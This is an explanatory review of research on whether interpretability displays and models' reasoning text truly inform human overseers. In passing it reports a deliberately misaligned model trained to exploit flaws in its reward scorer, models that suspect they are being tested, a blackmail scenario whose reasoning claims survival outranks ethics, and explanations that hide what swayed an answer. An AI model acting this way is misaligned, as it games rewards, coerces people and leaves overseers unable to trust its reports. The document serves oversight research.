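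The study in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) is closer to a test of extraction accuracy. Sixteen people were tested on two features of an image model, one for bare branches and one for water. For each feature, they looked at five images that strongly activated it and described what it responded to. They then predicted whether its activation would be low, medium or high in each of 16 regions of new images. Half of the new images strongly activated the feature and half were random. Participants took 25 minutes on average to do both features. At that rate, one person would need about 3,400 hours to work through an SAE with 16,384 features, but about 21 hours for a blind comparison of 50 features from a trained model with 50 from a random one.

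## Do text read-outs and attribution graphs inform their readers?

People who use a feature dashboard have to work out what its examples have in common. A text read-out describes an activation in ordinary English, so it should be easier to understand. Anthropic likewise contrasts read-outs with attribution graphs, which it describes as complex objects that trained researchers need to interpret carefully. But a read-out informs its readers only if its statements about the model are true.

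### How a read-out is made

Researchers make a read-out by having a second language model, called a verbaliser, describe an activation from the model they are studying. They put a placeholder in the verbaliser's prompt and replace the numbers that represent the placeholder with the activation.

Some verbalisers need no training, while others are trained on questions with known answers about activations. A natural language autoencoder, like the one that produced the rabbit read-out, doesn't need known answers. It pairs the verbaliser with a reconstructor, which is trained to rebuild the activation from the text alone.

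Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that an untrained verbaliser wrote nonsense, so they gave both networks a head start. They had Claude Opus 4.5 read passages of text and list the four or five features that a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The verbaliser learned to write these lists from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the lists. In the main training, the verbaliser learns to write more like the descriptions that gave the best reconstructions. The score is:

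share of variance recovered = 1 − (average squared error ÷ average squared distance from the mean activation)

A reconstructor that always produced the mean activation would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The head start alone gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4, about half what the fully trained systems reach.

### What the score rewards

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object to relying on reconstruction because a text can contain enough information to identify an activation and still describe it wrongly. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an example from Chalnev, who developed a similar method independently. Chalnev's read-outs identified the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time, yet simple linear probes were better at classifying the same activations.

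In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) tested read-outs from a publicly released autoencoder. Reconstructions from these read-outs scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Dingeto also changed individual claims to false alternatives and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Only about 2 per cent of 1,517 specific claims made a detectable difference. The reconstruction survived paraphrasing but collapsed when Dingeto masked the content words, which suggests that it depended on the general topic. The true share is probably higher because the test is insensitive. In a control, the test recovered a topic known to be in the activation only 28 per cent of the time.

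A false statement can even improve the score. If a verbaliser always wrote "silver key" when a story mentioned a lantern, the reconstructor could learn that "silver key" meant a lantern. The pair would rebuild the activation well, but the text would mislead a person. Dingeto found private codes of this kind in all five standard training runs on artificial stories and sales listings whose true content was known. With a separately trained reconstructor that had not learned the codes, the share of coded statements that mattered to the reconstruction fell from 53–89 per cent to 8–23 per cent.

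Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little evidence of hidden codes in the read-outs for Claude. Paraphrasing the read-outs or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly. However, a code that consistently substitutes one meaning for another might survive both changes.

The score can also fail to reward a true statement. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four possible activations, which can be pictured as arrows of length 1 pointing north, south, east and west. A read-out that correctly places the arrow on the east–west line rules out half the possibilities, but the reconstructor has to output a single answer. If it outputs "east", its squared error is 0 when the arrow points east and 4 when it points west, or 2 on average. It could have achieved the same average without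 the read-out, so writing the read-out doesn't improve the verbaliser's score.

### How many statements are true?

Lek and colleagues had a language model compare read-outs from four released autoencoders with the text that the original model had processed. Between 76 and 93 per cent of the read-outs' claims were unsupported or contradicted by the text. But when given only a read-out, another language model picked the true continuation of the text from ten options 97 to 99 per cent of the time. One source text gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The read-out correctly indicated that the passage was about someone's real name, but gave three different wrong names.

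A claim about an activation can be true even if the text doesn't support it. When Claude Opus 4.6 had read only the first line of the couplet, nothing in the text would have supported a claim that it was about to write "rabbit", but the claim would have been right about the model. The figures therefore probably overstate how often read-outs are wrong, though three incompatible names for one person are hard to explain this way.

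Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that text read-outs for Claude Opus 4.6 were more reliable about a passage's general theme than about specific details. One read-out correctly identified a passage's topic as Korean historical records but named a source the passage did not mention. Statements that recurred in the read-outs for neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. The researchers advise reading for themes and repeated points, then checking them with another method. They found these patterns in statements about the text, and the patterns may not hold for statements about the model's reasoning.

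Readers' opinions may be a particularly poor guide to how informative these displays are. As training progressed, the read-outs for Claude became more informative, but their writing quality declined. Lek and colleagues found the same pattern in three open models. They also found that unsupported claims increased, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. People asked to rate clarity would presumably prefer the read-outs from earlier in training, which contain less information about the activation. Lek and colleagues propose a training method that also rewards a read-out for narrowing down the possible activations. This method kept most of the gain in information while limiting the growth of unsupported claims and writing faults.

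### Checking statements about the model

Because nobody can check directly whether a model suspected that it was being tested, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed conditions that should make the suspicion stronger or weaker. Read-outs mentioned testing more often in safety and capability tests than in ordinary use. Rewriting the test prompts to be more realistic reduced these mentions or left them as frequent. Adjusting the activations towards or away from the idea of being tested also had the expected effect. These results are good evidence that the read-outs respond to something relevant, but they don't make the percentages of transcripts showing suspicion meaningful in themselves. The researchers counted a transcript if any of 50 sampled read-outs showed suspicion, so a larger sample would have given a higher figure.

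They also tested whether editing a read-out would change the model's output. They replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", edited the related words to match, and had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations. Adding the difference between the two to the model's own activation changed the rhyme as intended about half the time. This result shows that the direction for "mouse" can affect the output, but it doesn't confirm the read-out's other statements.

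Read-outs have also suggested explanations that researchers could verify. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and its read-outs referred to Russian well before the answer began. This led the researchers to training examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. Even if many of their details were wrong, the read-outs were useful because the researchers could check the training data.

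### Could the reader have learned it from the input?

A read-out may be true and still teach an overseer nothing new, if it only repeats what the model was given. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?*, tested two earlier methods for this problem. They define privileged information as information that can be learned only by inspecting the model's internals. In Patchscopes, the verbaliser needs no training if it is the same model as the one under study. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains the verbaliser to answer questions about activations.

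They started with factual questions that earlier researchers had used to evaluate verbalisers, such as which currency a country uses. As a control, they gave the same language model the original text and the question, but no activation. With Llama 3, the control answered 64 per cent of questions correctly, the same as LIT and well above Patchscopes (38 per cent). With Ministral, the control scored 68 per cent, LIT 61 and Patchscopes 27. High scores on these questions are therefore no evidence that a verbaliser reveals anything beyond the input.

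In a second experiment, the researchers trained a network to recover the input text from the activations, then had a language model answer questions using the recovered text. On most of the six kinds of question, the best version of this method did about as well as LIT or better. A verbaliser could therefore also get its answers by recovering the input text and answering from that.

In the most direct test, the researchers trained a model on biographies of invented people, giving each person's country, favourite food and other details. The model therefore stored facts that the verbaliser had not been trained on. When the details fitted the stereotypes associated with each name, LIT named the right country 72 per cent of the time. That fell to 3 per cent after the researchers shuffled the details among the people. When the names and details were wholly imaginary, both methods scored zero on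 every question.

This result shows how a verbaliser can seem to read an activation while guessing from a name. It is weaker evidence that the verbalisers missed privileged information that was available. In a follow-up with fewer possible answers, a linear probe recovered the imaginary facts from the activations 25 per cent of the time, where chance was 10 per cent. Both verbalisers still scored zero, even though LIT's verbaliser had learned the same biographies. The activations therefore contained some of the information, but apparently little of it in a form that a simple probe could use.

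The same problem complicates the evidence for natural language autoencoders, a later method. In one test, an AI auditor had to find the hidden motive of a deliberately misaligned version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Developers had trained this version on documents describing supposed flaws in the system that scored its answers, and then to exploit those flaws. Without access to the training data, the auditor found the motive 12 to 15 per cent of the time with the autoencoders' read-outs and less than 3 per cent of the time without them, even when it had other interpretability tools.

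But the verbaliser had started as a copy of the misaligned model, so it may have already contained information about the flaws before it received any activation. The source of the clue may not matter to an auditor looking for a motive, but it matters to anyone who takes the read-out as evidence of what the model was representing at that moment. Giving the same verbaliser activations from an ordinary version of Haiku could test this. If the read-outs still mentioned the flaws, they would be sham displays.

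Overseers may also want a read-out to show what caused an answer. In *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence*, Sood asked two models survey questions with and without pressure towards one answer, such as a claim that most people had chosen it. Sood then trained a classifier on the words in the read-outs. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the classifier scored at least 0.98 at identifying which answer the model gave. It scored 0.81 and 0.92 at identifying which answer the pressure favoured, in the two cases where Sood could measure this. But it scored only 0.58 to 0.60 at identifying whether the pressure had changed the answer.

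Linear probes on the same activations did better on that last question, so the activations contained information that the classifier did not find in the read-outs. Adding a true sentence about the influence helped the reconstructor no more than adding its opposite, so training may never have rewarded such statements. One person conducted this audit, an AI system ran the experiments, and a classifier that counts words could miss subtler hints. The classifier did much better on another dataset (0.83 to 0.92), but that dataset had only 32 distinct claims and much repeated wording.

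### Models that explain themselves

If a verbaliser tends to report its own knowledge, it should do better when it shares the knowledge of the model it describes. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) found evidence for this in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They trained several language models to answer three kinds of question about a target model: which inputs activate a given feature, how the output would change if one activation were replaced, and whether removing a hint from the prompt would change the answer.

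A copy of the target generally explained it better than other models did, including more capable ones. For example, Llama 3.1 8B described its own features better than a Llama model with nearly nine times as many parameters did. On questions about hints, Qwen explained both models better than Llama did, but each model explained itself better than it explained the other.

The two 2025 papers are compatible. Verbalisers failed when they had to report facts that only the target knew, and did better when they resembled the target. For feature descriptions, a high score partly means agreement with another fallible display, because the training answers came from automatic labels, which can be wrong in the ways described for dashboards. The other two kinds of question have more reliable answers because the researchers made each change and ran the model.

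### When tools help an AI reader

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues tested whether readers learn more about a model from interpretability tools than from its own answers and explanations. They trained 720 small language models to make yes/no decisions about cars, films or requests to an AI system. Each input had ten properties, but the decision depended on only one to four of them, combined in a decision tree. For instance, one model answered "yes" if oversight was low, logging was off and a risk score was above 70. A third of the models learned to give their true reasons, another third learned to give reasons from an unrelated rule, and the rest learned to answer without giving reasons.

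The reader was an AI agent. It saw ten inputs with the model's answers, plus at most one extra source of information. GPT-5.1 wrote down the rule it inferred, and GPT-4.1 used that rule to predict the model's decisions on 90 new inputs. The table shows how often the predictions were correct. The 90 per cent intervals are about 2 points either way.

| Extra information | Models trained without explanations | Models trained on true explanations | Models trained on misleading explanations |
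|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Gradient attribution | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| SAE features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

Zhong and colleagues found that the model's own explanation was the most useful source when it was true. When it was missing or misleading, gradient attribution and a related method, relevance patching, helped most. SAE features and circuit tracing, the method behind attribution graphs, made no reliable difference. They did not test text read-outs.

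Several of the tools gave each property of a car a score. Whether the model's rule used a property accounted for about 56 per cent of the variation in scores from relevance patching, 19 per cent for plain gradients, and about 2 per cent or less for SAE features. The SAE features apparently reflected the properties in the input, whether or not the model used them.

Relevance patching helped more with finding the right properties than with predicting decisions. For models without explanations, it raised scores from 62 to 78 per cent on a measure that penalises both missed and wrongly named properties. But someone who knows that a rule uses the risk score still needs to know the threshold to predict decisions. When rules used four properties, accuracy was below 61 per cent with every tool.

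The AI reader did not make full use of its ten examples. A simple program that saw only those examples, but knew that the rule was a decision tree, averaged between 76 and 79 per cent, about the same as the AI reader with gradient attribution. The better tools may therefore have helped partly by making up for the reader's weak reasoning.

### How attribution graphs are computed

An attribution graph starts from the features that were active for one particular output. For each pair of features in different layers, researchers calculate how fast the later feature would change if the earlier one changed slightly. They multiply this rate by a change in the earlier feature to estimate the effect:

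estimated change in later feature = strength of link × change in earlier feature

Researchers then prune the graph, because the full version is too large to read, by removing features and links with little estimated influence on the output. The pruned graph describes the effects of small changes around one input. It omits features that were inactive on that input, even those that a slightly different input would have activated.

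Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, tested how much this matters for SAEs that keep a fixed number of features. Suppose an SAE keeps the two highest-scoring features, and three features score 1.00, 0.62 and 0.60. Removing a feature in an earlier layer lowers the second score to 0.57 and raises the third to 0.63. The third feature now replaces the second, so the second's activation falls from 0.62 to 0 and the third's rises from 0 to 0.63. A standard graph would predict that the second falls only to 0.57, and would omit the third.

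Such swaps were common in the small Pythia models that Li tested. Removing one feature changed which features were active in the next layer 74 to 89 per cent of the time. For one pair of SAEs, the standard graph's median error was 0.74, on a scale where predicting no change scores 1. Li's corrected version, which recalculates which features are active, reduced the error to 0.12.

In a test of subject–verb agreement, the corrected graph was worse at predicting how the model's output would change. The features that switched on or off implied a bigger change in the model's activation than occurred, so some of the switching seems to come from the SAE's cutoff rather than from the model. A reader who saw one feature replace another could be right about the SAE but overestimate the change in the model.

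These figures may not apply to the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a far larger model. With another type of SAE, which keeps every feature with a positive score, features switching on or off accounted for only about 5 per cent of the change. But no graph of active features shows what would happen if an inactive one became active, and readers may not notice this gap, as with the open statements about the disease-risk displays.

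### AI readers and human readers

The readers in these experiments were language models, simple classifiers or the researchers themselves. Two of the researchers who developed the read-outs for Claude judged whether each of 186 read-outs indicated that the model suspected it was being tested, and they agreed with an automatic grader 97 per cent of the time. This is encouraging evidence that people and AI readers understand the read-outs the same way, but both people were experts, and the comparison didn't test whether the read-outs were true.

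When an AI reader answers correctly from a display alone, the display probably contains useful information, but a person might not find it. A classifier can exploit differences in word frequency, across hundreds of read-outs, that are too small for a person to notice. A failure is harder to interpret, because an AI reader can miss information that is there. Sood planted a distinctive word in every read-out from a case where pressure had changed the answer. A language model acting as judge could have scored perfectly by noticing the word, but it didn't.

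People also have less time than AI graders. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 read-outs of about 500 tokens each from every transcript, which adds up to about 25,000 tokens, or nearly 20,000 English words. An AI grader can read all of them, but a person would probably read a handful and could easily miss the themes that recur across the rest.

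## Do people read a model's reasoning text the way the model uses it?

Few people will ever see a text read-out or an attribution graph, but many AI users see a model's reasoning text, or a summary of it, beside the answer. They often take this text for a record of how the model reached the answer.

Readers may want to learn several things from a model's reasoning text. Suppose a model works out how far James runs in a week if he does three 60-metre sprints three times a week. A reader could ask which earlier sentences led the model to write a later one, whether the working contains a mistake, whether the answer of 540 metres is right, or what the model would say if James ran four times a week. Only the first question is directly about how the model produced its text. Anyone who can multiply can check the working and the answer without learning anything about the model, and the last question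 is about the model's behaviour.

### Which sentences influenced later ones?

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, measured influence by deleting sentences. They took the reasoning texts that two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, wrote for 15 school maths problems. To find out what a target sentence depended on, they deleted one earlier sentence, kept everything else up to the target, and had the model write the next sentence again. In symbols, sentence *c* influences target *t* if

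M(problem, sentences before *t* without *c*) differs in meaning from M(problem, all sentences before *t*)

where M is the next sentence the model writes. Another language model scored how similar the two versions were, and the researchers used only clear cases of sameness or difference. They also made the models always choose the most likely next word, so that a change could come only from the deletion.

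Eighty people with at least a bachelor's degree then answered 50 questions each. Each question showed the problem, the reasoning up to the target sentence and four marked sentences, exactly one of which was influential. As a hint, participants also saw the beginning of the sentence the model wrote when the influential one was missing. On average, they were right 29 per cent of the time, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Individual scores ranged from 12 to 48 per cent.

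One question used the problem about James. The target sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters", and the options were:

- A: an opening remark that James is doing sprints
- B: a restatement of the problem, including the length of each sprint
- C: "Hmm, let me break this down step by step."
- D: "First, let's understand the components here."

The correct answer is C, although B looks like the natural choice because it is the only option that mentions 60 metres. When C was deleted, the model's next sentence began "So first, maybe I should find". Deleting B made no difference, probably because the problem itself still gave the length of each sprint. It is harder to explain why C mattered and D didn't, since D serves much the same purpose and is closer to the target.

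In a problem about the price of 16 glasses, the model reached a total of $64 and then wrote "Wait, is that right?" At least half of the participants thought this question depended on an earlier calculation of the discounted price, but it depended on the opening words, "Okay, let's see", 17 sentences earlier. Without them, the model skipped the check and began to state the total.

Nothing in the text connects those opening words to the later check. A reader could understand every sentence and still be unable to find the right answer, so the low scores may reflect what reasoning text leaves out more than how well people read it. Levy and colleagues did not estimate how well an ideal reader could do from the text alone.

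The average combines two very different scores, 37.8 per cent on DeepSeek-R1's texts and 20.9 per cent on Qwen's. The Qwen score is further below chance than luck would explain, which means that particular wrong options attracted people. Perhaps Qwen uses its text in a way that readers find less natural, but each model supplied only about 25 questions, and Qwen's may have been harder.

### Does agreement or confidence help?

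Levy and colleagues also checked whether the most popular answer was right. Participants showed high agreement on 25 questions, meaning that at least half of them chose the same option. The most popular answer was right on 42 per cent of these questions according to the abstract, but 40 per cent according to the body of the paper. The correct figure must be 40 per cent, or 10 questions, because 42 per cent of 25 is 10.5.

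The most popular answer was right on 10 of the 25 questions with more agreement and 10 of the 25 with less, or 40 per cent in each group, so strong agreement was no sign that people were right. The most popular answers still did better than the average participant, and random choices would get at least 20 of the 50 questions right only about 1 per cent of the time. Levy and colleagues are therefore a little harsh in calling the consensus "a shared illusion".

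Participants' estimates of how well they would do, given on a five-point scale, also did not reliably predict their scores (correlation −0.09, 95 per cent interval roughly −0.30 to 0.14). This is weak evidence about whether people can judge their own ability at the task, because luck accounts for around half of the variance in the scores. Participants did no better if they spent longer on a question, had a technical background or used AI often. The researchers did not test whether feedback could help people improve.

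### Is deleting a sentence a fair test of influence?

The participants knew what influence meant in the test, because they were asked which sentence's absence would change the target. But an overseer may understand influence differently.

Deleting a sentence can fail to reveal its influence if something else can take its place, as may have happened with the restated problem in the question about James. Disabling one part of a network has the same limitation. The test also cannot assess the sentence just before the target, because the model will write that sentence again if it is deleted. Readers might have recognised that sentence's influence more easily than the influence of the distant sentences they had to choose from.

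A change in the next sentence can also be trivial. Without "let me break this down step by step", the model might have mentioned the 60 metres one sentence later and still reached 540. The test would count this change as influence, though it would matter little to an overseer.

Choosing the most likely word every time also means that a deletion counts as influence only if it changes which word is most likely. Suppose a model has a 51 per cent chance of beginning its next sentence one way and a 49 per cent chance of beginning it another way. A deletion that swaps these figures counts, but one that lowers the chance of the original beginning from 95 to 55 per cent doesn't, even though it changes the probability by 20 times as much.

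In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue that a single reasoning text is never enough to establish influence, because a model could have written many others from the same prompt. They restart the model at a given sentence 100 times, keep the versions in which the new sentence means something different, and compare how often each outcome follows. The removed idea may reappear later in the text, so they repeat the process until it no longer does. They call the number of attempts this takes the sentence's resilience.

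Macar and colleagues applied this method to a fictional scenario in which models resort to blackmail. Some reasoning texts include statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", which a reader would naturally take as the motive. In all four models tested, such statements were the easiest kind to remove, and removing them hardly changed how often the model chose blackmail. Sentences in which the model planned the blackmail had larger effects. Macar and colleagues conclude that the statements about survival are closer to rationalisations than to causes. However, their test removes only the statement, so it can't rule out that something in the activations corresponds to a self-preservation motive and affects the decision even when the model doesn't write it down.

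Influence may also be spread across so many sentences that readers have no single correct one to pick. Macar and colleagues gave a smaller DeepSeek model multiple-choice questions with a hint favouring a wrong option, such as a claim that a professor had chosen it. They selected 40 reasoning texts that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then gave the model the same questions without the hint, added the first part of each text, and let the model continue. The more of the text they included, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. The model also wrote "Wait" 30 per cent less often when it had seen a hint, a difference that a reader with only one text could not notice.

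These results make the exact 29 per cent figure hard to interpret, but they support the broader conclusion that sentences that read like reasons may have little effect. A better test would score people against a graded measure of influence, such as the one proposed in *Thought Anchors* (2025), which estimates each sentence's direct effect on every later sentence. If people still scored close to chance, the deletion method could not explain the result.

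### Does the text contain an error?

People can look for errors in reasoning text without assuming anything about how the model used it, but even this is difficult when the text is long. In *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026), nine experienced users examined a reasoning text that contained errors. Several complained that such texts were too long, and four said they couldn't trace conclusions back to premises. The researchers built a tool, ReasonDiag, that flags possible errors and draws the reasoning as a diagram linking premises to conclusions. They interviewed 16 people and report that the tool helped them understand the reasoning and find faulty steps.

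A language model creates the links in the diagram by reading the text and listing the premises of each step, so they show the logic of the argument, not measured influence. A diagram of the problem about James would probably link "Each sprint is 60 meters" to the restated problem, as a person would, and not to "let me break this down step by step". Someone looking for a mistake needs these logical links, but they could reinforce a false idea of how the model produced the text.

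In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) compared six formats for reasoning text by planting errors in them. They prompted GPT-5 in six ways to solve problems in arithmetic, logic and general knowledge, and kept only the problems it solved correctly every time. They put a single false calculation or false premise into some of the texts. Fifty people recruited in university classes each saw one problem in all six formats, some with an error and some without, and said where the error was, if there was one. Participants also used a different problem to rate how easy each format was to understand, and chose a favourite format at the end.

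| Format | Favourite | Ease of understanding (1–5) | False alarms on correct texts | Planted errors located |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 3.66 | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Plain chain of thought | 22% | 4.12 | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Most common of five chains | 0% | 3.61 | 12.5% | 73.2% |
| Plan, then solution (Plan-and-Solve) | 26% | 3.62 | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| Series of smaller problems (Least-to-Most) | 22% | 3.28 | 20.8% | 90.5% |
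| General template, then solution | 14% | 3.08 | 17.4% | 52.2% |

Lim and colleagues emphasise the mismatch between which formats people preferred and how well they performed with them. Plan-and-Solve was the most popular format, but people located only 57 per cent of the errors in it, compared with 96 per cent in plain chains of thought. Each person judged each format once, so each percentage is based on only roughly 20 to 25 judgements, but a gap that large is still unlikely to be due to chance. The difference in false alarms, about 2 people out of 26 against 5 out of 26, could easily be due to chance, and so could Plan-and-Solve's lead in popularity of 13 votes to 11.

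People found plain chains of thought the easiest format to understand, though they preferred another. Across the six formats, the share of errors located has a rank correlation of about 0.5 with ease and about 0.06 with preference. With only six formats, neither figure is evidence of a general pattern. But a developer who chose a format by ease rather than preference would have picked the one in which people found the most errors.

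More specific questions also produced better answers than the general one about preference. Participants most often chose plain chains of thought as the format that made errors easiest to detect, and Least-to-Most as the one that made them easiest to locate. Least-to-Most came second for locating errors, but it also had the most false alarms. Participants apparently didn't notice this, and people who flag a correct text as wrong won't find out unless someone tells them.

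The formats differed in length and wording as well as structure, so it is unclear which of these caused the differences in results. The general-knowledge problems had planted errors in only two of the formats, which makes the comparison between formats less even. Participants could also compare six versions of the same solution, so an error may have stood out because the other versions disagreed with it, whereas an overseer usually has only one version.

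Lim and colleagues also asked people which step led most directly to the final answer. They measured only whether people agreed with each other, because they thought the correct step was too hard to define. Agreement was low in every format, at 0.11 to 0.37 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It was only 0.30 even in the format where people found nearly every error.

### Is the answer right?

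Formats designed for readers may not help them judge the answer, even when readers like them. In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Schröppel, 2026), a model wrote its reasoning as a series of self-contained steps. Each step stated its goal, premises and result, and readers could click on references to earlier steps. Eighty people checked a model's solutions to four maths problems, two of which it had solved incorrectly. Thirty-seven saw the new format and 43 saw an ordinary chain of thought.

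| Measure | New format | Ordinary chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of use (1–7) | 6.09 | 5.69 |
| Usefulness (1–7) | 5.83 | 5.43 |
| Solutions judged correctly | 62% | 68% |
| People who spotted at least one wrong solution | 13 of 37 | 24 of 43 |

Participants rated the new format significantly higher for both ease of use and usefulness. The difference in judgements was not significant, and its 95 per cent interval runs from about 17 points worse to 5 points better, so a large benefit is unlikely. The difference in the last row suggests harm, but it also falls just short of significance. Schröppel suggests that length may have cancelled out the advantages of the structure, since the new format's texts were about three times as long.

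These participants could have done the sums themselves. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) wanted participants who had to depend on the explanation, as an overseer may have to with a very capable model, so they gave high-school graduates problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from DeepSeek-R1. Each person judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgement.

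Five groups of 25 people saw different displays. One group saw only the answer, another also saw the model's full reasoning text, and a third saw a summary of that text. The other two groups saw explanations that a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote afterwards. One of these groups saw arguments that the answer was right, and the other saw arguments for and against it, which the researchers call a dual explanation.

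| Display | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Share of accepted answers that were wrong | Correct judgements | Called helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60% | 54% | 47% | 54% | – |
| Reasoning text | 75% | 54% | 42% | 60% | 57% |
| Summary of reasoning | 66% | 51% | 44% | 56% | 64% |
| Argument for the answer | 74% | 58% | 44% | 58% | 83% |
| Dual explanation | 68% | 47% | 41% | 60% | 72% |

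Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning text makes people accept answers whether or not they are right, and that only the dual explanation helps people tell right answers from wrong ones, but their figures don't support this contrast. False trust, their term for the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was highest among people who saw no explanation, which the researchers attribute to participants' limited knowledge of the subjects. People who saw the reasoning text accepted many more right answers than people who saw only the answer, and no more wrong ones. They also made as many correct judgements as people who saw dual explanations. Their d′, a measure of how well people tell right answers from wrong ones, was about 0.57, compared with 0.54 for dual explanations and 0.16 for the answer alone.

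Dual explanations made people more cautious. They accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw the reasoning text, but also fewer right ones. This is a good trade when accepting a wrong answer is harmful, as it often is in oversight. But each acceptance rate is based on about 100 judgements and is uncertain by around 10 points either way. The 6.6-point gain in correct judgements over showing the answer alone has an interval of roughly −3 to 16 points, so the experiment does not establish that either display helps.

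Among participants who said they could not solve a problem, those shown the reasoning text judged 59 per cent of answers correctly, compared with 57 per cent for those shown dual explanations and 47 per cent for those shown only the answer. These participants most resemble an overseer who can't check the work, and dual explanations gave them no clear advantage over reasoning text.

Participants also rated whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said this most often of the argument for the answer, at 83 per cent, although a different model had written it afterwards. They said it least often of the reasoning text, at 57 per cent, although it was the only one of these displays that DeepSeek-R1 had produced on the way to the answer. Reasoning text may not be faithful either, but there is much less reason to expect an argument from a model that played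 no part in producing the answer to explain where it came from. People seem to have rated how well each explanation justified the answer, not how much it revealed about the process.

People also accepted the answer more often when they found the reasoning text helpful (87 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent when they didn't), but they judged the answer correctly less often (56 per cent compared with 67 per cent). With dual explanations, they did so more often when they found the explanation helpful (64 per cent compared with 51 per cent). Neither difference in accuracy is large enough to rule out chance. The link between helpfulness and acceptance is much stronger, but it could run in either direction, because people who have decided that an answer is right may be more likely to find its explanation helpful.

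### What would the model do on a related input?

The most favourable evidence for models' explanations comes from a version of counterfactual simulation, in which readers predict how a model will respond to a changed input. Earlier tests often planted a misleading hint and checked whether the model admitted using it. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that such tests stop working as models improve, because the hints seldom mislead newer models.

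They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 7,000 pairs of questions. In one set, a model read a description of a patient, said whether the patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. A predictor then had to say how the model would answer for a similar patient. For most of the questions, the second case was a real record from the same dataset that differed from the first in no more than two respects, such as age or type of chest pain. Each predictor made one prediction knowing only the model's original answer and another after also reading its explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

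normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if an explanation raises accuracy from 70 to 79 per cent, it adds 9 of the 30 points available, which counts as a gain of 30 per cent. Across the 18 models, gains ranged from 11 to 37 per cent, or 4 to 11 percentage points. The paper reports the same conclusion for reasoning text as for models' explanations to users.

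All five predictors were language models, although a forum summary by Mayne and colleagues presents the measure as a test of whether explanations "help people predict" behaviour. Language models may fill the gaps in an explanation much as the model that wrote it would, whereas people tend to fill them with their own reasoning. People might also disagree about what an explanation implies, as the annotators of GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's explanations did. The result shows that the explanations contain useful information about behaviour, but not how much of it a person would extract.

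Some explanations also suggested the wrong prediction. For 5 to 15 per cent of the pairs, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would follow a principle of not actively intervening. This explanation implied that it would also not swerve if the men and women were exchanged, but it did swerve when the researchers exchanged them.

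When the task was to predict someone's income, misleading explanations were about 1.4 times as common if the two people differed in education as if they didn't. Differences in sex, race or age had almost no effect, so such failures don't seem to come mainly from models concealing a bias. Mayne and colleagues suggest that models have trouble describing how they use the facts that matter most to the task.

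They also replaced each explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations helped the predictors more, even when the other model was stronger. This fits the earlier finding that a copy of a model can describe that model better than more capable models can. It suggests that the explanations contain some self-knowledge, but not necessarily knowledge of the computation behind a particular answer. As Mayne and colleagues note, a model may have learned facts about itself in training. Its explanation could then be correct that it gives great weight to chest pain, and help a reader predict its next diagnosis, even if the model had no access to how it reached this one.

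## How should a display be tested before overseers rely on it?

Several of the experiments with people lacked a comparison group that saw no display, so it is hard to say what readers learned from the displays. A team can avoid such gaps by planning its comparisons in advance. Suppose a team has built a dashboard that shows, for each feature of a language model, a label and the 20 excerpts that activate the feature most strongly. The team wants to know whether reviewers can tell from the dashboard which texts activate a feature.

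### Four groups of reviewers

The team draws 100 features at random instead of picking the clearest ones, and each reviewer judges 20 of them. For each feature, the reviewer sees two pairs of new texts and chooses the text in each pair that they think activates the feature more. The team has already run the texts through the model, so it knows the right answers. One pair contains a text from the top tenth of the feature's activations. The other contains a text from the middle of the range, because the strongest examples can be a poor guide to weaker ones.

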